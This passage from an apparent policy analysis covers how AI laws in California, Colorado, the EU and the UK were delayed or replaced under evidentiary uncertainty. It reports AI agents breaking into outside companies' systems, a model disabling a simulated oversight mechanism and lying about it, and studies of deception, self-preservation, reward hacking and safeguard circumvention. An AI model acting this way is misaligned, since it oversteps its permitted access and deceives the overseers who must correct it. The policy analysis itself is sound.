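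Whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 in 2024 is less certain. A report led partly by a critic of SB 1047 made it easier for him to approve a law that some companies still opposed. Federal policy had also changed. In his 2024 veto message, he could point to a federal institute that was writing safety guidance. By the time he signed SB 53 a year later, President Trump had rescinded the executive order on AI that was in force at the time of the veto, and House Republicans had tried to ban state AI laws. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

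Newsom asked for a study, received it within nine months and signed a law three months later. The House task force's report led to no comparable federal law in almost two years. Newsom could decide on his own that the inquiry was over, but in Congress that decision depends on party leaders, committee chairs and both chambers.

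## Case histories: laws postponed in Colorado and the European Union, and a bill not introduced in the United Kingdom

Colorado did the opposite of California. Its governor signed an AI law despite his doubts and left the inquiry until afterwards. Legislators then postponed the law and replaced it before any company had to comply with it. The European Union also postponed duties it had adopted, and the British government has not yet introduced the frontier AI bill it promised in 2024.

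### Colorado's 2024 law

SB 24-205 dealt with a near-term harm, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or medical care. From February 1, 2026, developers and deployers (the businesses and public bodies that use such systems) would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a deployer could show that care by running a risk management programme, assessing the impact of each system and reviewing it every year. It could also tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Developers and deployers would also have had to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it.

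The bill passed on May 8, 2024, four weeks after its introduction. The vote was 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. The Colorado Technology Association called the process "rushed", according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". He worried that a "complex compliance regime" would hold back innovation, and that differing state laws would deter competition. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that his administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The attorney general's office worried instead that the bill contained too few safeguards.

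### What the Colorado inquiry found

On June 13, 2024, less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, proposed changes to the law in a letter to businesses (State of Colorado, 2024). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI, move duties from small companies that use AI to the developers, and replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. They were also "open to delays". The state's leaders had announced this direction before the legislature's AI task force first met to discuss the law, on August 29.

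The task force had 26 members and met six times. It heard from a law professor, technology companies, civil liberties groups and state agencies. Judging by the list of sessions in the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), nobody presented measurements of how often these systems discriminate in Colorado or what compliance would cost. The members sorted proposed amendments by how much support they had. They agreed on a few minor ones but could not make substantive recommendations on the most disputed questions, including how much care companies should owe and whether deployers with fewer than 50 employees should stay exempt. Data on small firms might have helped them decide on the exemption. Most of the other disputes were about who should bear a burden, and industry and public interest members would probably have disagreed about that whatever the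 data showed.

Legislators failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, Rodriguez introduced a bill to rewrite it, but the Senate amended the bill so that it only changed the law's start date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *User/subject right in Act concerning measures to increase transparency*. Polis signed the bill on August 28, 2025, delaying the law's duties until June 30, 2026.

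The official cost estimate for that bill, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), reports that state agencies disagreed about which computer systems the law covered. In 2024 the legislature's analysts had thought that the law did not clearly apply to any existing state system, but software companies then added generative AI to ordinary office products. The Judicial Department thought the law covered a program that assigns risk scores to people on probation. It asked for seven extra staff to comply and received half a position. The agencies discovered this disagreement because they were preparing for a deadline, so postponing a law without setting a new date might remove the reason for that work.

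### Repeal and replacement

In March 2026 a new working group appointed by Polis unanimously agreed on a proposal. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said there were "many caveats" to the members' yes votes, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). The resulting bill, SB 26-189, went from introduction to signature in two weeks. The Senate gave it final approval 34 to 1, and the House passed it 57 to 6. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, and that its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

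The new law settled some of the questions that had defeated the task force:

| Question left open in 2025 | Answer in the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Should companies owe a duty of care to prevent discrimination? | No, although existing discrimination law still applies |
| Should they get a chance to fix a violation before the state sues? | Yes, 60 days where a fix is possible, until 2030 |
| What appeal should a rejected person have? | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable |
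| How much must AI contribute to a decision for the law to apply? | It must "materially influence" the decision, with details left to the attorney general |

Legislators could have given any of these answers in 2024, because none depended on a new finding about AI. But the two-year delay did affect the compromise. The June 2024 letter had proposed sending consumers' appeals to the attorney general and easing the burden on smaller deployers, but the 2026 law requires deployers to offer the review themselves and places most of the duties on them. Rodriguez had told KUNC that his priorities were access to the decision and an opportunity to correct it, and the final law includes a version of both.

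Elon Musk's company xAI added pressure by suing on April 9, 2026, after the working group had published its proposal but before legislators had a bill. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that it is unconstitutional to make companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes. This argument does not depend on how often the systems discriminate.

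On April 27 the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. Jones Walker notes in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) that companies must comply from January 1, but the state may be unable to enforce the law until later.

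The inquiry resolved almost none of the uncertainty its supporters had cited. Polis feared that the law would hold back innovation, but it never took effect, so nobody could observe whether it did. The question of scope is also still open. The attorney general's proposed rules of August 2026 left it unclear when a tool "materially influences" a decision, according to *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (Mondaq, 2026). A revised version in October gave more detail on which uses are too trivial to count. On October 26, the last day for comments, business groups complained about the "tight window for implementation", according to *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (Grande, 2026). Their complaint had some merit, since the rules were unfinished with ten weeks to go, but it came more than two years after Polis had signed the first law and praised its long preparation period.

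Colorado also gave up much of the evidence it might have gained. The new law drops the impact assessments and the 90-day reports of discrimination. Companies must keep records for three years, but they no longer have to look for discrimination or report it to the state. California made a similar choice when it dropped outside audits from SB 53.

### The European draft that ChatGPT overtook

Colorado modelled its 2024 law on the European Union's approach of placing heavier duties on riskier uses, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The EU postponed its own duties for high-risk uses about ten weeks after Colorado replaced that law.

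The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. Its draft classified AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing whom to hire. But it had no dedicated rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The same model can write code, answer medical questions and rank job applicants.

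OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. National governments had already been discussing rules for general-purpose AI and included some in the position they adopted that December. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on August 1, 2024. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic" risks.

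This is good evidence for the worry about legislating early. If the EU had adopted the 2021 draft within a year, its comprehensive AI law would have had no dedicated rules for the technology that soon dominated the debate. The draft is also relevant to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a system, because a law based on use can miss a dangerous model that has no particular use.

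The case for waiting is weaker than it first looks, though. The gap in the draft was visible before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers filled it without starting again. They could also have amended the Act once it was in force. The Commission proposed the first substantive amendment, the AI Omnibus, on November 19, 2025, and the EU's institutions signed it less than eight months later. A law can therefore still be changed after it takes effect, although an amendment that gives companies more time probably faces less resistance than one that adds duties.

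### The standards that were not ready

The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or credit assessment. Many of these duties are worded generally, such as the requirement that a high-risk system have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards were supposed to turn such wording into tests and procedures. A company that followed an officially recognised standard could presume it complied with the matching part of the law.

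In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2, 2026, for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could have obeyed the Act without a standard, but it would have had to decide for itself how many errors were acceptable and how to test for them, then hope that regulators in 27 countries agreed. If the eventual standard used different tests, the company might have had to do the work again. Companies lacked an agreed way to show that they had complied. More research on whether AI is dangerous would not have helped, because the EU had already decided that these uses were risky enough to regulate.

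In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, or on fixed final dates if it never did. This trigger clause depended on whether companies had the means to comply, not on what AI systems could do.

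Lawmakers dropped the trigger and kept the final dates. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delays at 16 and 12 months, respectively.

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also mean that slow work on standards cannot by itself delay the law, which matters because many of the people who write the standards work for companies that will have to follow them. But the standards could still be unfinished in December 2027, and the EU would then have to let the duties take effect anyway or postpone them again.

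### Objections to the European postponement

People who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for protection against harms the EU has already judged serious. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider plan to loosen digital laws, including this delay. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The missing standards were a much better reason to postpone some duties than others, because a company can register an AI system, or tell people it is using one, without a finished accuracy standard.

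The delay could also affect some systems after it ends. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Moving the start date gives companies 16 more months to put stand-alone systems on the market and qualify. A hiring tool that a company launches in late 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could stay exempt for years.

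Another objection is that the delay may discourage companies from preparing on time for 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original start date. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time gained little from it, while those that had risked waiting for a delay saved the expense.

However, National Law Review cautions against treating the postponement as a broad pause on AI regulation. The Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to request information from their developers, which began in August 2026. It also banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. The EU thus kept its rules for the most capable models while delaying those on hiring and credit, where the evidence of harm is generally stronger. This choice is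 hard to explain if lawmakers delayed the rules because they doubted the danger.

### The British bill that never came

The obstacles that slowed Congress were much weaker in the United Kingdom. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A British government with such a majority largely controls the House of Commons' timetable and can pass most bills it wants. In the King's Speech on July 17, 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said it would seek "appropriate legislation" on these developers, but the accompanying list of bills included no AI bill.

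That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the law would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's AI institute more independence. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that this would take at least another year. Neither reason was a lack of government knowledge about what frontier models could do.

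Ministers later stressed a different approach. In an answer from February 2026, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Regulators of medicine or finance, for example, would deal with AI in their own fields. This works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic tool but is less suited to a frontier model that its developer is still testing internally, because nobody in a regulated field is using the model yet.

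Members of Parliament debated AI safety on December 10, 2025, in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they could not vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government declined to support the bill but left open narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

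The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026, lists no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee had questioned Narayan, Google, Microsoft and Meta during its inquiry. Its proposal covers much more than the few developers Labour promised in 2024 to regulate, and Sobel's bill differs from both. Supporters of legislation therefore also disagree about what it should do, which makes it easier for ministers to wait.

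### An institute without a statute

The United Kingdom's experience suggests that better information about frontier AI does not necessarily lead to legislation. The government has not introduced a bill, although it is better informed than most. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding, many times what Congress allowed its American counterpart in 2024. The institute tests leading models, often before release, and reports to the government. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

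Ministers have cited the institute in answer to questions about regulation, as two exchanges recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show. In May 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly. Narayan named the institute, support for companies that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use. In July, in a House of Lords exchange on AI legislation, a minister said the institute gave the government "the best understanding of model capabilities as they advance". The minister also said the government was bringing forward a bill on regulation, but its purpose was economic growth.

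An institute that studies AI can apparently make a law seem less urgent, because ministers can point to it as action on the risks. It is also possible that the institute's private findings persuaded ministers that a law was unnecessary, but outsiders cannot check this. But the institute has no legal right to inspect models and depends on developers' cooperation. By not introducing the promised bill, which would have made testing agreements binding, the government left its own source of information dependent on that cooperation.

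### Three kinds of missing information

| | What was unknown | Who asked for time | What was learned in the time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Which systems the law covered, and what compliance would cost | The governor and technology companies | Agencies disagreed about coverage; nothing about the law's effect on innovation or discrimination |
| European Union | How a company could show that it complied | Companies, then the Commission | Not yet clear, because the extra time runs to 2027 and 2028 |
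| United Kingdom | Which kind of law to adopt | Ministers | Much about what models can do, but little about which law would work |

In Colorado and the European Union, public bodies were responsible for supplying much of the missing information. A legislature or attorney general can define "materially influence", and the Commission can publish guidance, without waiting for a discovery about AI. In the economists' models, the decision-maker usually waits for news from outside, but here learning anything depended largely on whether officials and standards committees finished their work. A postponement therefore needed staff and deadlines for that work as much as it needed a new start date.

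Of the three, the European Union had the best justification for delay, because it identified a specific gap that more time could close. Colorado's legislators postponed their law in 2025 without naming any question that anyone had to answer by the new date. The British government has set no date for introducing a bill, and nobody outside it can tell what it would need to learn first.

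## How evidence gaps interact with the choice between near-term harms and catastrophic risks

British supporters of AI legislation disagree about which dangers a law should address, and so do members of Congress. The dispute is partly about evidence, because near-term harms already have victims, while the evidence for catastrophic risks so far consists mostly of test results and forecasts.

### Court records and forecasts

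In September 2026 a US court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for cybercrimes that included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). A legislator who doubts that fake intimate images hurt anyone can look up the case. There has been no AI-designed pandemic to study, so legislators have to judge that risk from capability evaluations, smaller incidents, models and experts' forecasts.

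The absence of past disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one, so a decade without a catastrophe would do little to distinguish a 1% annual risk from no risk. But a single survey can show that a common harm exists. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

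Near-term harms are also hard to measure. The survey could count only people who knew about the images and were willing to say so. Most other evidence on fake content comes from incident databases, which miss cases that embarrassed victims never report. A rising count may also partly reflect more press coverage. Discrimination is even harder to detect, because a rejected job applicant rarely learns how the software scored everyone else. Laboratory studies show that AI can manipulate people's beliefs, but Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. A legislature that insisted on measured real-world harm would therefore exclude some near-term problems as well.

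It would exclude almost everything about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then repeated the exercise with two imaginary raters, one stricter and one more generous.

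| Property | Stricter rater | Actual rating | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (pursuing complex goals independently) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, self-preservation, reward hacking (scoring well by unintended shortcuts) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training) | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
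| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (for example, knowing when it is being tested) | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The columns apply different standards to the same studies, so a strict reader would call six of the eight properties speculative, while a generous reader would call none of them speculative.

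Better experiments may not close the gap either. No study in the review scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous properties, perhaps no study responsibly could, because researchers cannot release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. The review therefore advises regulators to adjust the evidence they expect to the kind of risk. One objection is that regulators could then act on any fear that nobody can test, but the review would use the lower standard mainly to justify gathering more evidence. Three of its six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so a critic of the institute would not expect the review's cautious verdict.

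Experts can also read similar evidence in opposite ways. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests. The later review rates situational awareness weakly implausible, because a model that recognises a published test may just have memorised it, and because models failed in the study with the best methods. That review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its rating may already be out of date.

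### How the disagreement could slow a law

Each side can discount the other's evidence. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that a *Washington Post* article a week later called the danger "purely hypothetical". Someone who fears extinction may accept all the figures about fake images and still think them irrelevant. If legislators do the same, a hearing that presents both kinds of evidence could change no minds. Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills persuaded mainly those already inclined to agree, which suggests this could happen.

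Near-term harms and catastrophic risks may also compete for legislative time. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to take up data centers, frontier safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on infrastructure permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. The Senate could not spend the same time on frontier safety, though it might not have done so even without the bill.

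A bill can also lose one group's support by serving the other. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with that list, but that they could struggle to convince constituents that the result addressed all their concerns. The list does not cover loss of control of a frontier model. Likewise, a bill confined to mass-casualty events, as SB 1047 largely was, offers little to someone whose main worry is biased hiring software.

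A bill that covered both near-term harms and catastrophic risks would not necessarily be easier to pass, because it would attract more opponents as well as more supporters. Employers might fight its hiring rules and AI developers its safety duties, even if neither group cared about the rest of the bill.

### The case for each priority

The best argument for starting with near-term harms is that the victims exist and a legislature can find out whether it has helped them. If a removal rule fails, complaints will continue and legislators can amend it. Enforcing such rules would also give agencies practice with AI before they face anything worse. Focusing on these harms may also win more public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 respondents, argues that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure,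 while concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. That argument is about campaigning, though, and does not show that catastrophic risks are any smaller.

The case for putting catastrophic risks first is that amending a law after a disaster is too late to prevent it. *Big bang, low bar* defends taking such risks seriously against the *Nature* editorial, and its title refers to the principle that the larger a possible harm, the less proof is needed to act on it. In one often-cited survey, the median machine-learning expert gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. If that were even roughly right, the expected loss would be far larger than that from fraud or fake images. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates altogether, and multiplying a very large loss by an uncalibrated probability can make almost any precaution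 look worthwhile.

Others reject the choice between near-term harms and catastrophic risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes a similar point about public concern. Some measures address both. Mandatory incident reports could reveal a fraud scheme or an AI agent that evades its developer's controls, and whistleblower protections help employees who discover either. Testing how persuasive a model is, or whether it can copy itself, helps assess the risks of both criminal misuse and loss of control.

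Some measures address only near-term harms or only catastrophic risks. Making a website delete a fake image, for example, does nothing about a model that could help build a weapon, and a rejected job applicant gains nothing from securing a model's weights against theft. Legislators who agree on the measures that address both would still have to decide what to do next.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

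In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

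Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with opening text about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much the outcomes would matter.

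| Effect of reading existential-risk headlines | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
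| The same | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | +0.07 | No |

If participants had been distracted from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the May rating of impact fell, and its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a true drop of 0.42 unlikely, at least among the people Hoes and Gilardi recruited that month. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

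This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that readers have a fixed amount of worry and so worrying about extinction leaves less for near-term harms. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of months of coverage. They also took place in 2024, before AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and public opinion may have changed since.

More importantly, legislative time is limited in a way that concern is not. A respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends Tuesday morning on a superintelligence hearing cannot use that time for one on hiring software. Staff, research money and agency attention are also limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against the idea that catastrophic risks distract individuals from near-term harms, but treats the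 question as open for institutions. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at policy and public debate rather than individuals, and finds the claim that existential risk distracts from current harms largely unsupported. Attention to current harms has not fallen as talk of existential risk has grown, and in some cases it has also risen. This makes severe crowding-out unlikely but can't rule out a milder effect. Attention to AI as a whole was growing, so current harms might have received even more of it without talk of extinction.

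The evidence on legislators themselves is only indirect. In the 2021 email experiment, ethical and economic themes drew equal interest from state legislative offices, but neither theme was about catastrophe. A proper test would compare committee hours and floor votes on near-term bills before and after a surge of alarm such as that of September 2026. It should check whether frontier bills take time from near-term ones, and also whether the reverse happens.

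### A near-term harm that Congress did legislate on

Congress passed a law on fake intimate images two years after AI scientists and chief executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Concern about catastrophic risks may leave lawmakers less time for near-term harms, but it did not prevent this bill from passing.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors, so Strahler's 15 years must reflect several counts or other crimes. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

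The Take It Down Act passed quickly for AI legislation. Senator Cory Booker briefly held it up in mid-2024 over vague wording and broad criminal penalties. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical account, reports that he negotiated modest changes after a public backlash that included pressure from victims' families. The Senate passed the revised bill by unanimous consent in February 2025. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2 (Senate Commerce Committee, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*), and Trump signed it on May 19.

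When Congress passed the bill, legislators had real cases but did not have good figures on how common or severe the harm was. Bengio and colleagues still found those figures lacking a year later. Congress seems to have been satisfied that the harm was real without waiting to learn its extent. But documented harm does not guarantee a law. The bill on AI-assisted fraud has stalled, although a new law is less urgent there because fraud is already a crime.

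The Act's narrow remedy probably explains why it faced no powerful opposition. The Act punishes people who publish or threaten to publish images and puts duties on platforms that host them. It doesn't set requirements for how AI developers build or test models. *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), lists technology companies among more than a hundred organisations that endorsed the bill. But a bill that requires little of developers can also fail, as the AI Safety Institute bill did.

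Legislators were also largely extending existing rules to a new kind of image. Over the previous 12 years, states had passed laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and in 2022 Congress let victims sue in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Legislators had no comparable precedent for frontier AI.

Sympathetic victims are the best explanation for the bill's speed. Booker dropped his hold just after pressure from their families, and few politicians would want to explain to them why the bill had to wait. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that First Lady Melania Trump also strongly backed the bill and that the administration made it a priority. We can't tell from one law which of these advantages was essential, because it had all of them. Comparing it with the fraud and institute bills suggests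 that victims and their allies got the bill floor time, and that its narrow scope kept opponents from using that time against it.

Congress acted without certainty about the remedy, too. The Act never defines "publish", so a court may have to decide whether sending an image to one person counts. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the removal section mentions "intimate visual depictions" but not "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes. A court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, though the definitions also support the opposite reading. Critics had raised free-speech objections as well. Legislators accepted more doubt about how this law would work than many of them accept for frontier AI, where they cite doubt as a reason to wait.

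### When agents broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents entered outside companies' computer systems without permission, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. These incidents matter to the dispute because they had outside victims, unlike laboratory studies of loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Before 2026, much of the evidence on tendency came from staged experiments. In one, a model told to achieve its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. A sceptic could fairly object that the experiment's design had prompted this behaviour.

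That reply is less convincing when agents have broken into a real company without being asked to. The incidents show that agents can take harmful steps outside their instructions, and that developers sometimes run them in settings where they can do so. They also weaken the argument that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, since OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

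Known break-ins by AI agents support only part of the argument about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the Associated Press still describes AI that evades human control altogether as a concern about the future. A break-in does not show that an agent could keep itself running against people trying to stop it, or that it broke in to gain power or survive. An agent may break into another system as a shortcut to completing a task in a security test, which would be reward hacking with serious consequences. Outsiders also cannot tell from a few known incidents how often break-ins happen, because they do not know how many similar runs ended harmlessly or how many break-ins went unnoticed.

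Hacking a company causes harm now, so the incidents are relevant to both sides of the dispute, as are some of the resulting bills. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed letting people hold the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, and Lori Trahan has a similar bill, according to Crowell & Moring. A legislator could vote for either bill while dismissing the risk of human extinction from AI. The incidents also encouraged much broader proposals, such as a ban on superintelligence, which depend on risks that are still forecasts.

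### Why more data may not settle it

The urgency of catastrophic risks depends on when much more capable systems will arrive, and experts disagree about that. Bengio and colleagues think progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The scenarios the OECD prepared for them cover the same range.

People who accept the same measurements can still disagree by years about when AI will reach a given capability. Researchers found that the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2025, the best model succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about 2.5 hours. Reaching tasks that take a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would require six more doublings, or three and a half years at the measured pace. It would take less than two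 years if the pace doubled, and might take much longer if data or investment ran short. Past measurements don't show which of these will happen. Bengio and colleagues think that supplies of power and chips will probably allow continued growth until 2030, but they don't know whether investors will keep paying for it.

Experts also disagree about what capable systems would do. Some think AI will never acquire the abilities needed to escape control, or that people would notice and stop it. Others consider human extinction plausible. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That is five times the median estimate in the expert survey, though his phrase covers more than extinction.

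Some of this disagreement will shrink as new models show whether the trend in task length has continued. Further incidents, or their absence, will also provide some evidence about monitoring. But by the time the evidence clearly favours the shortest forecasts, a legislature may have little time left to act on it.

Other parts of the dispute are about values. Suppose a legislature has time for only one of two bills. The first would certainly prevent 10 units of harm to people alive today. The second would reduce the chance of a 10,000-unit catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, which also prevents 10 units on average. Better research could show that the reduction is half or twice as large, but legislators would still have to decide whether to prefer a certain benefit to a small chance of an enormous one, how much weight to give people not yet born, and whether those already suffering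 from AI have a stronger claim to assistance.

The writing group for the *International AI Safety Report* included Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took opposing positions on how much evidence to demand before regulating AI, and Sayash Kapoor, who rejects probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They could work on a common account of the evidence partly because the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Legislators, however, have to vote on policy as well as assess the evidence.

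## Laws written to produce the missing information

Legislators who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much weight to give it, can still vote for the same law if it mainly serves to gather information. An information-producing law requires developers or agencies to test, disclose or report, so that later decisions rest on better evidence. In the invented two-period example, a reporting law that was effective and imposed little burden was worth passing whether or not the main rule could be repealed.

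Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote an early federal bill of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that draws on the test data, according to an unofficial copy at congress.wiki. Besides gathering information, the bill would bar any developer that refused to take part from releasing its model. Even so, a senator could support it without first deciding which permanent rules the tests would justify.

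Legislators have five main instruments for this purpose: disclosure, incident reporting, testing, trigger clauses, and sunset or review clauses. Most bills combine several.

### Disclosure

Disclosure mainly reduces uncertainty about what developers have built and how they manage its risks. In March 2026 three House members introduced a transparency bill because the public generally cannot find out how companies train and test their models or what data they use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

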